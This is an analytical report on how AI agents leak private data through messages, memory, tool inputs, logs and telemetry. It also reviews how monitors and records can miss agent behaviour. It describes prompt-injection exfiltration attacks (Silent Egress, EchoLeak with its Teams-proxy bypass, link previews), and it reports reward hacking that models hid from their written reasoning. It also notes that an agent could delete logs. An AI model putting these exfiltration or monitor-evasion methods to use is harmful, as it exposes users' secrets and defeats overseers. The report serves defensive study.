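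The study ran every scenario on five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Because of the models' age, the rates may not hold for the agents that companies use now. The researchers excluded 21 runs that timed out or had incomplete records, which left 4,979 traces. Each trace contains two attempts at the same task, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent.

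### Results for outputs, messages and memory

With two agents, private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into messages between the agents in 68.8%, and into shared memory in 46.7%. A single agent leaked data into its final output more often, in 43.2% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured instructions may partly explain this difference. But the two-agent system leaked data through at least one channel in 68.9% of runs, because it had channels that the single agent lacked.

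An auditor who read only the messages would have found nearly all of the leaking runs. Memory never leaked unless the messages or the final output did too.

The AgentLeak abstract states that checks on final outputs miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all 4,979 runs, including those that leaked nothing. In 2,076 runs, the final output was clean while the messages or memory leaked. Because 68.9% of runs had some leak, a company that checked only final outputs would miss about 60% of the leaking runs (41.7/68.9).

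The last column of this table applies the same correction to each model.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Internal leak, clean output | Share of leaking runs an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
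| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least by every measure, but an output check would have missed a larger share of its leaking runs than of any other model's. The output reveals least about the rest of the run for the two models with the cleanest outputs. If newer models have even cleaner outputs, checking the output will become less useful for detecting internal leaks.

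Attacks made little difference to how often agents' internal messages leaked private data. Half of the scenarios were benign, and the others included attacks ranging from planted text to compromised tools. Messages leaked data in 69.3% of benign runs, 70.6% of runs with weak attacks and 66.3% of runs with strong ones. Most of the leakage therefore looks like carelessness by the agents. The paper also reports that about 80% of attacks succeeded, but benign runs leaked so often that this figure is poor evidence of how much leakage the attacks added.

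A separate test of four software frameworks for building agents found message leaks in 28 to 35% of benign runs, compared with 68.8% in the main study. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but attacks can't explain it, because benign runs in the main study leaked just as often as the rest. The choice of scenarios probably affects the rate a great deal, and 68.8% is not a reliable forecast for a different system.

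### Tool inputs and recorded reasoning

The smaller study used 100 scenarios per model. Agents put unnecessary private data into tool inputs in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and up to 86% with Llama 3.3 70B. The rates for logs were higher, and the gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 74% for tool inputs and 85% for logs. For every model, in more than 65% of scenarios, data leaked through a tool input or a log but not through the final output.

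AgentLeak defines its log channel to include telemetry and system logs, but the study measured private data only in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, which agent software often records. The results are therefore not evidence about build logs or the telemetry that coding tools send to their makers.

The 11-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means that the model sometimes wrote private data in its reasoning but left it out of the tool call. Anyone who reads the log can still see that data, even though whoever runs the tool can't. With only 100 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction seems more reliable, because all five models leaked more in logs than in tool inputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often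 reveal user data in their reasoning even when the final answer looks safe.

To demonstrate how such data gets into tool inputs, the researchers built an investment-advice system with deliberate flaws, including an instruction to verify a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. They ran each of five models once. Four put private data into tool inputs, but none included any in its final output. The agents were largely following the developer's instructions.

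### Finding private data in a log

A company that wants to keep such logs can try to remove the private data first. AgentLeak compares several methods for detecting private data on 1,000 labelled passages.

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 8% | 0% |
| Pattern matching and entity recognition | 18% | 0.2% |
| A language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
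| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The pattern matching searched for unique markers that the researchers had planted in the vaults. Entity recognition, which looks for names and similar items, was used with searches for known formats such as card numbers and diagnostic codes. Both mostly failed because agents tend to reword private data. An agent may write that a patient is being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code, or that an account holds over $50,000 without giving the exact balance. In a breakdown of 226 detected leaks, 184 were rewordings that only the judge caught.

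Pattern matching should find far more than 8% of leaked access keys. Keys often have recognisable formats, and an agent has little reason to reword one, since only the exact key works. Pattern matching would do much worse with a sentence explaining that the product has an unpatched security hole.

The judge makes a different kind of mistake, flagging harmless passages as leaks. About half of the test passages seem to have contained leaks, whereas real logs consist mostly of harmless text. If 1% of passages contain a leak, then at the full pipeline's error rates only about one in six flagged passages would actually contain one. That many false alarms would exhaust anyone reviewing the flags by hand, but they matter less for automatic removal, where each one removes a line of debugging information.

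A company that removes passages automatically could make the judge stricter by lowering its similarity threshold. On a separate set of 200 passages, lowering the threshold from 0.72 to 0.60 cut the share of missed leaks from 7.4% to 2.8% but raised false alarms from 4.8% to 12.4%.

The judge also has to read the private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that a company can run on its own machines, and gave it only the passage and a masked identifier. A company that sent its logs to an outside provider for cleaning would create another leak.

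These error rates affect the main results too. AgentLeak describes its leak rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but this ignores the judge's false alarms. If the full pipeline's error rates applied to whole runs, the true rate would be about 72% for messages, which is higher than reported, and 25% for final outputs, which is lower. Messages would still leak far more often than final outputs. A human expert agreed with 94 of 100 detected leaks.

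### Why the output filter did not help internally

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a smaller set of benign scenarios that required more disclosure than usual. Without a defence, final outputs leaked private data in 48% of runs and internal channels in 31%. A filter that removed private data from the final output cut leaks there to 1% of runs, but internal channels still leaked in 31%.

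This happens because the filter receives only the final output, after the coordinator has sent its messages and the agents have written to memory. It doesn't read those channels or influence what the agents do next. A company that added the filter and measured leaks only in the final output would see them almost disappear, while leaks through messages and memory continued.

Instructions to respect privacy, which the agents receive before they act, reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. The models apparently took privacy to concern only what the user sees.

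A prototype that inspected the internal channels was much more effective. It masked unnecessary vault fields in messages and memory, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% over 120 scenarios. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data it had masked. In another test, where agents could not share any sensitive data, they completed only 35 to 65% of tasks.

The benchmark gave the prototype a list of every private field and a list of the fields each task needed, which real systems lack. A software company would have to write those lists itself, and it can't easily say in advance which parts of a repository an agent will need to fix a bug. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, recommends information-flow control, in which labels stay attached to the data and determine where it may go.

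### Exposure and leakage

One could object that most of AgentLeak's "leaks" harm nobody, because the agents exchanging the data may all have permission to see it. Sharing data inside one system exposes it but may never lead to harm.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish three levels:

- a policy violation, where an agent shares more than the task needs
- added risk, where the extra copies give a compromised agent or a careless log more to reveal
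- an actual breach, where the data reaches someone who should not have it

AgentLeak primarily measures the first level and the conditions for the second, and it doesn't claim that every case is a breach. It argues that the first level can already matter legally, because European data protection law and similar rules elsewhere require organisations to limit data use to what is necessary. It also concedes that a company may reasonably accept internal sharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs.

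The objection is strong against the figures for messages and memory, because an access key that one coding agent passes to another stays inside the company unless the messages end up in a trace on somebody else's server. It is weaker against the figures for tool inputs, which AgentLeak defines as data sent to external services, but the study has much less data on these. The 68.8% for messages comes from almost 5,000 runs, while the 62 to 86% for tool inputs comes from 100 scenarios per model.

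Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, built the distinction into their measurements. Their method, CIPL, separates four things that AgentLeak partly merges. For an access key in the coding agent's environment settings, they would be:

- the sensitive source, which is the settings file
- internal exposure, which happens when the agent reads the key into its working context
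- the observable channel, such as a web request that an outsider can read
- recoverable leakage, which is whatever the outsider can reconstruct from that request

For each attempt j, let Uⱼ be the set of private items the system used and Vⱼ the set an attacker could recover. Leakage is complete if the attacker could recover everything the system used (Uⱼ ⊆ Vⱼ). There is some leakage if Vⱼ contains at least one item. An agent can therefore have high exposure without any leakage, but AgentLeak's rule does not allow for this when the data is unnecessary.

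Huang and colleagues tested four agents (two with memory, one that retrieved documents and one that used tools) on five models from MiniMax, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They used prompts meant to make the agents reveal private data. The agents with memory revealed all the private data they had used, in every attempt and on every model. The document agent revealed some in 80 to 98% of attempts but all of it in at most 21%. The agent with tools revealed some in 27 to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and on whether the data appeared in the tool's input or in a result that the attacker could see.

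Retrieving more documents did not always make leaks more complete. When the document agent retrieved four documents per question, one MiniMax model leaked something every time but revealed the full set in only 5.6% of attempts, compared with 21% at the default of two documents.

When Huang and colleagues also gave the agent with tools ordinary prompts that didn't ask for private data, leakage fell to between 0 and 6.7% of attempts. This seems to contradict AgentLeak, where tool inputs contained unnecessary data in most scenarios and attacks barely affected the other channels. But the tasks were very different. The CIPL agent worked with a store of five items, while AgentLeak's agents received vaults of about 29 fields and workflows that encouraged them to pass data along. How much an agent leaks without being attacked probably depends heavily on how much data it receives and what its instructions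 tell it to pass on, so a software company has to measure its own system.

The two studies also differ in how well exact matching worked. It missed only 12 of 100 CIPL outputs that leaked something. An agent that complies with a request for private records tends to copy them, whereas AgentLeak's agents mostly summarised records while doing their work. Pattern-based log cleaning may therefore catch many thefts made through direct requests but miss most leaks that happen during ordinary work.

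Neither study covers an agent's whole range of side effects. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent against a single privacy policy in all the places it handles data. AgentLeak comes fairly close in design but has large-scale results for only three of its seven channels.

### Written reasoning as a record

Private data accumulates in recorded reasoning, but monitors also use that reasoning to find out why an agent did something. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, found that a model reading another model's reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that it always passes. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it monitored.

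That makes the reasoning worth keeping, but it is an incomplete record. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported early evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

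Talk about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quoted some of them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

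This was one small run, which did not contribute to any production model. But in a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other kinds of training may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study of openly available models, used a common penalty for drifting too far from a model's original behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Developers use the penalty for reasons unrelated to monitoring, so they could make the record of a model's reasoning less reliable without noticing.

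Future traces may also contain less reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. A trace of such a model can still contain every command and its result, but a monitor would have less evidence of why the agent ran them.

For the software company, the reasoning log is therefore sensitive and incomplete. It may contain an access key that never appeared in the patch, and it may omit that the agent disabled a test. The company needs the software that runs the agent to keep a separate record of commands, file changes and network requests, so that the record doesn't depend on what the model writes.

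Training an agent to keep private data out of its reasoning would improve its score on AgentLeak's log test, but Google's experience suggests that the agent might learn to use the data without mentioning it. Removing private data from the stored log afterwards avoids this risk, as long as nobody uses the result to reward or penalise the model.

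## Coding-agent telemetry: what is recorded and what is missing

A coding agent consists of a language model, usually on the vendor's servers, and an agent program on the developer's machine. To read a file or run a test, the model returns a tool call, a short structured instruction with an identifier, a tool name and arguments. The agent program carries out the call and sends the result back to the model, so it is a natural place to record commands and file changes separately from the model's reasoning.

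The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) can both produce such a record as telemetry. By default, it contains little about what the agent did, and even the most detailed settings leave gaps.

### From the agent to the store

The agent program creates a record of each event, such as a tool finishing. It sends these records in batches to a collector, a separate program that can filter them and forward them to a searchable store. The store may be the company's own database or an outside service. AWS, for example, publishes instructions for sending Codex telemetry to its CloudWatch service.

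Both agents use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and sending these records. It has three main types:

- A metric is a number that the program updates over time, such as the number of sessions, the cost or the lines of code added.
- An event records one thing that happened, such as a user submitting a prompt or approving a command.
- A span records an operation with a beginning and an end, and links it to the operation that caused it. In Claude Code, each prompt starts a span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow are attached to it.

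OpenTelemetry calls a set of linked spans a trace. A trace may hold only names and timings, so it can contain much less than a full record of an agent's messages and results. When the software company's agent fixes the failing test, the metrics give the cost of the run, the events show that the agent ran three shell commands, and the spans show that the second command took 40 seconds. This telemetry can omit the text of the commands.

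The vendors also collect their own telemetry. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex regularly sends OpenAI anonymous usage and health data unless someone turns this off. The data can include the name of the tool that Codex used, but not the command. Claude Code sends a similar, separate stream to Anthropic. A company that checks only where its own telemetry goes would miss both streams.

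### One command in three records

*Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026), a study for the security company Origin, followed single commands from Claude Code through three records. A proxy captured the traffic between the agent program and the model, a local collector received the telemetry, and Windows recorded every program that started. The study tested only Claude Code, so the comparison with Codex below relies on the vendors' documentation.

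The first command wrote a line of text to a file. All three records agreed that it ran, but each contained different information.

| Record | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to and from the model | The tool, the command, the call's identifier and the result | What the machine did to carry out the command |
| Claude Code's telemetry | The tool, the command, the same identifier, success, a duration of 373 milliseconds and the size of the result | The content of the result, and code that Claude Code had added around the command |
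| Windows process record | Two programs starting, with their full command lines and parent programs | The prompt, the identifier, and any files the programs read or wrote |

The result size here was zero because the command's output went into the file. If the software company's agent instead printed its environment settings while debugging, the telemetry might report a successful command with a 2,000-byte result. A reviewer could not tell from the event whether those bytes included an access key.

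The Windows record also showed that Claude Code had placed the model's command inside a longer PowerShell script, one line of which saved the current folder's path to a temporary file. Running the command therefore wrote two files, though the telemetry showed only one. The auditors of Secure Xenix had the same problem because their records listed an operation but not everything it changed.

### What the default settings record

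Neither program sends telemetry to a company's collector until someone configures it to. Holmwood had turned on nearly every option, so most companies will collect less. The table below follows Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as of October 2026.

| Option | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, once export is on | Tool names, success or failure, durations, sizes, and the lengths of prompts and responses | Commands, file names and all content |
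| Tool details | Commands, file paths, web addresses and error messages | Results, and parts of long arguments |
| Tool content, which requires spans | Command output, file contents and web results, up to 60 KB each by default | The output of any call that ends in an error |
| Raw requests and responses | The whole conversation with the model, including tool results | The model's extended reasoning |

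The missing output from failed calls matters because investigators often want to examine failures. The tool-details option does at least record the error message.

Codex also leaves out the text of prompts by default. But its tool-result event includes a snippet of the output, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's equivalent gives only the output's size. Once a company turns on export, Codex's defaults are therefore more likely than Claude Code's to show that the agent printed a key, but also to copy that key into the log.

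The programs also differ in who can change these settings. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's files. In Claude Code, a project's files can't turn telemetry on or redirect it, but they can switch off a type of record unless the company has set that option centrally. Companies should do so, since an agent often works on code that outsiders contributed.

An empty log can have other causes too. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that Codex emitted no telemetry when another program used it as a tool server, though OpenAI may have fixed this since. Codex also can't reach its collector if the company using it has blocked its network access, so the company has to open a path out of the protected system to monitor it. A session without records should probably count as a fault to investigate. Companies can find such sessions by comparing the log with the usage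 on the vendor's bill.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* take a similar position on content. They define common names for the details of a model request, require the operation type and provider name, and recommend recording the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Prompts, responses and system instructions are opt-in, so a program can follow the standard without recording any of them. The conventions warn that the messages are likely to contain sensitive information.

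OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to their own repository (*Moved*). In August 2026, TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, described the conventions as still under development and content capture as still opt-in.

### Telemetry as a second copy of the secrets

These defaults are cautious because full telemetry contains whatever the agent handled. If the company records tool content and the agent reads a configuration file with an access key in it, the telemetry store will contain the key too. People without access to the repository can often search the store, and it may keep records long after the agent's machine is gone.

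LiteLLM, software that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models, had a bug in how it logged guardrails, the checks a company runs on requests. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), if a company's own guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM copied the request's hidden headers into its spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces. Those headers could include access keys in plain text, which anyone with access to the telemetry store could then read. LiteLLM fixed the bug in March 2026 but listed its duration as unknown, so companies could not easily tell which of their old logs were affected.

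Storing telemetry with an outside supplier adds the risk that the supplier's security fails. Braintrust, which sells tracing and evaluation of AI systems, discovered suspicious activity in one of its cloud accounts on May 4, 2026. Paganini (2026) reported in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that the intruders may have obtained keys that customers use to connect to AI models, and that Braintrust told customers to replace them. SecurityWeek quoted Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, who called every such tool "a credential warehouse", and reported one affected customer and usage spikes at three others.

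The Braintrust breach is good evidence that attackers target these suppliers, but customers had stored those keys with Braintrust deliberately, and the keys hadn't slipped into traces. For estimating how often traces contain secrets, the leak rates that El Yagoubi and colleagues measured in recorded reasoning are more relevant.

Several measures reduce the risk without giving up the content:

- Mistral's products remove recognisable secrets on the machine that produces the spans, before anything leaves it. The method relies on text patterns, and Mistral's *Data redaction* calls it "a safety net, not a guarantee".
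- OpenAI advises companies to use only collectors that they control, limit how long they keep records, and filter sensitive content at the collector. Filtering there comes later than Mistral's, so it helps only if the collector itself is trustworthy.
- Lin, in *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a note on a change to Codex, separates the two uses of telemetry. OpenAI's security staff receive logs with commands, outputs and sometimes prompts, while the traces for performance work leave content out.

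Lin's separation seems the most useful of these, because an engineer investigating a slow run doesn't need the contents of files. The security log is still just as sensitive, but far fewer people and suppliers have to receive it.

### How much a fuller record helps

Keeping the content is worth the risk only if it helps someone find out what went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. Of these, 44 come from SWE-Agent, a coding agent, and the rest come from two multi-agent systems.

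For each run, experts marked the component responsible for the failure and the step at which the failure became inevitable. An early mistake is not the decisive step if a later component was supposed to catch it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier does not catch it two steps later, the experts mark the verifier as responsible.

Chen and colleagues then gave language models the traces and asked them to find the component and the step. In the best of their methods that only read the trace, the model searches it by looking up fields as needed. They repeated the test after removing metadata (the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design), the inputs each agent had received, or both.

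| Information available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by 22% for identifying the responsible component and 76% for identifying the step. These are relative gains, and each is about 12 or 13 percentage points in absolute terms. The relative gain is probably larger for steps because you can often guess which agent was responsible from its role, but finding the step requires knowing what information the agent had at the time.

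Even with everything available, the models picked the wrong step in about 70% of runs. Letting them rerun the system from a suspicious point raised step accuracy only to 33%. The models had also received the correct answer to each task. Without it, accuracy fell to 59% for components and 26% for steps. Some of the errors may reflect debatable labels, because the experts' first, independent judgements of the decisive step agreed only moderately.

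These numbers measure language models, and human developers might do better or worse. Chen and colleagues provide a little evidence about people from an older benchmark whose traces contained only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of its 184 failures from the traces.

TraceElephant is most relevant to the software company after the company has discovered a leak. If its access key turns up on the internet, the company needs to find the step that exposed it, which is similar to finding the step that caused a failure. The benchmark doesn't test whether a fuller record helps anyone notice a leak. It also has no condition as sparse as Claude Code's default telemetry, which contains neither the model's text nor its commands. Even the sparsest traces in the test contained everything the agents wrote.

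The company should probably keep full content for its agents, but only for a limited time and in a store that few people can read. Without the content, it might know that a key leaked during a particular session but be unable to find out how.

### Records made inside and outside the agent program

Another problem is that an agent program produces its own telemetry, and more detailed settings can't solve this. Holmwood looked for cases where self-reporting made the telemetry incomplete or wrong.

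One command contained a variable that stood for the computer's name. The model traffic and the telemetry both recorded the variable, but PowerShell replaced it with the name before running the command, so only the Windows record contained the actual name. If the variable had stood for an access key, the telemetry would not have exposed the key, but it also would not have shown a monitor the full command that ran. The Windows record would have contained the key in plain text, so operating system records need the same protection as full telemetry.

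In another run, PowerShell interpreted part of an ordinary sentence as a second command and opened the calculator. The telemetry contained the sentence, but no sign that the calculator had started. Anthropic told Holmwood that this was expected behaviour for PowerShell. The Windows record of that run contained 27 program starts that neither of the other records explained. One was the calculator, and Claude Code had started the other 26 on its own. They included git commands, queries to the Windows registry and a check for other editors and agents on the machine. These look routine, but anyone relying on the telemetry would not have known about them.

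Holmwood also gave Claude Code a tool that did nothing except report success. The telemetry recorded a success, but Windows recorded no matching activity. More worryingly, a tool from an outside developer could do far more than it reports and produce the same telemetry. Holmwood also showed that an attacker with full control of the machine could alter the agent program so that its telemetry no longer matched its actions.

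Holmwood constructed these cases to make the records disagree, and some worked only part of the time. The cases show that gaps exist in one product on Windows, but not how often the gaps matter in ordinary use.

A record made outside the agent program avoids many of these problems. Chen and colleagues collected their traces with software between the agents and the model that copied every request and response, so they did not have to change the agents or trust them to report accurately. A company can do this with a proxy, although Holmwood warns that frequent updates and security checks on the connection make one hard to maintain. The company also needs the operating system's record, because a proxy can't show what happens on the machine after the model's command arrives.

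The operating system's record, by contrast, contains too many events and too little information to link them to the agent's actions. A session with a single tool call produced around 900 process events, even though Holmwood did not record file access. None of these events included the identifier shared by the model traffic and the telemetry. Holmwood could match the records only by putting a unique marker in each test command. Real commands have no such marker, so a company would have to rely on timing and on which program started which.

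OpenAI (2026) uses both ordinary security logs and Codex's own logs to monitor its staff's use of Codex. It says the security logs show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, and Codex's logs help explain why. When a security tool raises an alert, an AI agent reads the original request, the approvals and the tool results, then sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI records the text of prompts for this purpose, which Codex does not do by default.

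An agent may still be able to interfere with records made outside its own program. With administrator rights, it could delete the operating system's log or stop the program that collects it. The log is safer if the machine promptly sends it to a store that the agent's account can't change. A network gateway on a separate machine can also record connections.

With records from both sides, a monitor can look for mismatches, such as a program that started without a tool call or a reported success with no matching activity. But this check would have flagged all 26 unexplained program starts in Holmwood's run. The company first has to learn what its agent program normally does by itself, and that changes quickly. Holmwood's tests in August 2026 used versions 2.1.222 to 2.1.228 of Claude Code, and by October Anthropic's documentation referred to version 2.1.287.

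## Silent Egress: leaks through automatic link previews

To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. The server's operator receives that address even if the page doesn't exist, and many operators log every address they receive, including any private data in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an outsider can exploit this by using prompt injection to make a model request an address that contains private data.

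Every time an agent fetches a web page, it also sends a message, though people usually think of fetching as reading. A company may therefore let its coding agent read the web while forbidding it to send messages, and still leave it a way to send data. If each character in an address has 64 possible values, it carries 6 bits, so 43 characters in a single request are enough for a 256-bit key. Leaking a key of that size through the inode table in Secure Xenix took over five seconds.

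### Requests that no one thinks of as output

Chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in them to show its title and a preview image (Willison, 2024). PromptArmor, a security company, points out in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click. If an agent posts a link containing private data, the data leaves when the preview loads, even if nobody clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this in its default setup with the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw's users can turn previews off, and programs that post to Slack can do the same for their own messages.

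Similarly, when an agent's answer contains an image from another website, the program that displays the answer usually fetches the image immediately. A server can also reply with a redirect to a different address, which most programs then request automatically. A link that starts on a well-known site can therefore end on an attacker's server.

Some of these requests don't appear in the agent's own records either. If the software company's agent posts a link in the team chat, its telemetry may show the post, but the chat service makes the preview request.

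### The experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text planted in a web page could make an agent send out a secret. Egress means data leaving a protected system. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran their agent on qwen2.5:7b, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The agent had a tool for making web requests and an invented secret in its context, the text the model works from.

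In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent program automatically fetched the page and added its title, description, body text and links to the context. The description is metadata that search engines and previews use but people reading the page don't normally see. In the attack runs, one of these four parts contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. The automatic preview added this instruction to the context, and the agent's own web tool then sent the secret to the server.

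Lan and colleagues varied where they planted the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction called for one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

A request reached the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. The rate was 81% when the instruction was in the metadata and 88 to 93% when it was in the title, body or links. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95% of the runs where a request arrived, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a monitor that read only the final answers would have missed about 400 of the 423. The paper does not define a harmless answer, so the 95% is less certain than the number of requests.

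The 88.1% is a count of requests, and a request may arrive without the secret. The paper's full results allow a stricter count:

| Instruction | Runs | A request arrived | Sensitive data in the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the secret in one request | 240 | 238 (99%) | 232 (97%) |
| Spread it over several requests | 240 | 185 (77%) | 63 (26%) |

With one request, the secret leaked almost every time. The result for several requests is unclear because the paper reports a lower leak rate for the first three requests than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition. Sensitive data leaked in at least 295 of the 480 runs (61%), and the true figure is probably higher.

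### Why the study measured network traffic

Most earlier studies judged a prompt injection by its effect on the model's text. Lan and colleagues argue that this misses leaks that occur while the model gives a harmless answer, and AgentLeak also found such leaks to be common. A model could also mention a request that was never sent. Lan and colleagues ran the receiving server, so they could record directly what arrived.

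Silent Egress also reports 120 runs of the agent on clean pages, in which no request reached the test server. The paper presents this as evidence that network traffic is a reliable signal with few false alarms. But the clean pages contained no instruction to contact that server, so a count of zero was almost certain. A real coding agent contacts package registries and documentation sites all day, and the control runs don't show that a company could pick out one leak among those requests.

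### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case from public sources in *EchoLeak*.

The email contained instructions worded as if they were meant for its recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data. When the program displaying the answer tried to load the image, it sent the data out. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

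The flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, according to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a company's administrators prevent the attack.

Automatic loading made the attack much more dangerous because the employee did not have to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that did require a click. That flaw was discovered in February 2024 and fixed in July.

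The attack got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The list blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted only Microsoft's service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

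In the Silent Egress experiment, the agent made the request with a tool. Copilot only wrote text, and the program displaying its answer made the request, so a complete record of Copilot's tool calls would not have shown the leak. Checking the answer's underlying text could have found the image address, but Microsoft's link filter did check that text and did not recognise the format.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It completed the fix on its own servers before the public disclosure on June 11. In its advisory that day, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. On the usual ten-point scale,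 Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component.

No customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected anyone. GCVE's public database record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes a US government assessment from three days after the disclosure that lists no exploitation. Microsoft was well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but the statement Goldman quoted did not explain how the company knew.

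Customers would have found it harder to check for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in any record from the user's browser or the company's machines.

### Defences by where they act

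Lan and colleagues tested defences against one version of their attack, which put the instruction in the page's body and used a single request. Each row of this table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Where it acts | Agent tried to send | Request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | Prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around outside text | Prompt | 30 | 30 |
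| Both of these | Prompt | 17 | 17 |
| List of allowed destinations | Network | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | Network | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words linked to secrets | Content of the request | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | Content of the request | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | All of these places | 0 | 0 |

Prompt wording helped a little. The markers had no effect by themselves, and adding them to the instruction changed the result by three runs, which could easily be chance. Wording can only influence what the model does, and in this setup the model still followed the planted text more than half the time.

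The list of allowed sites blocked the leak in every run, although the agent tried to send the secret each time. The software that carries out requests enforces the list, so it works even if the model has been fooled. But the researchers deliberately used an attack server that no sensible list would include. The test confirms that the list blocks servers that aren't on it, but doesn't show how well it would stop an attacker who uses a permitted site.

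The block on suspicious addresses is weaker evidence. The paper calls it "redirect detection", but it only checked addresses for suspicious features, and none of these runs used a redirect. One of those features was a word that also appears in the paper's example attack addresses. An attacker who chose an ordinary-looking address might well have got through.

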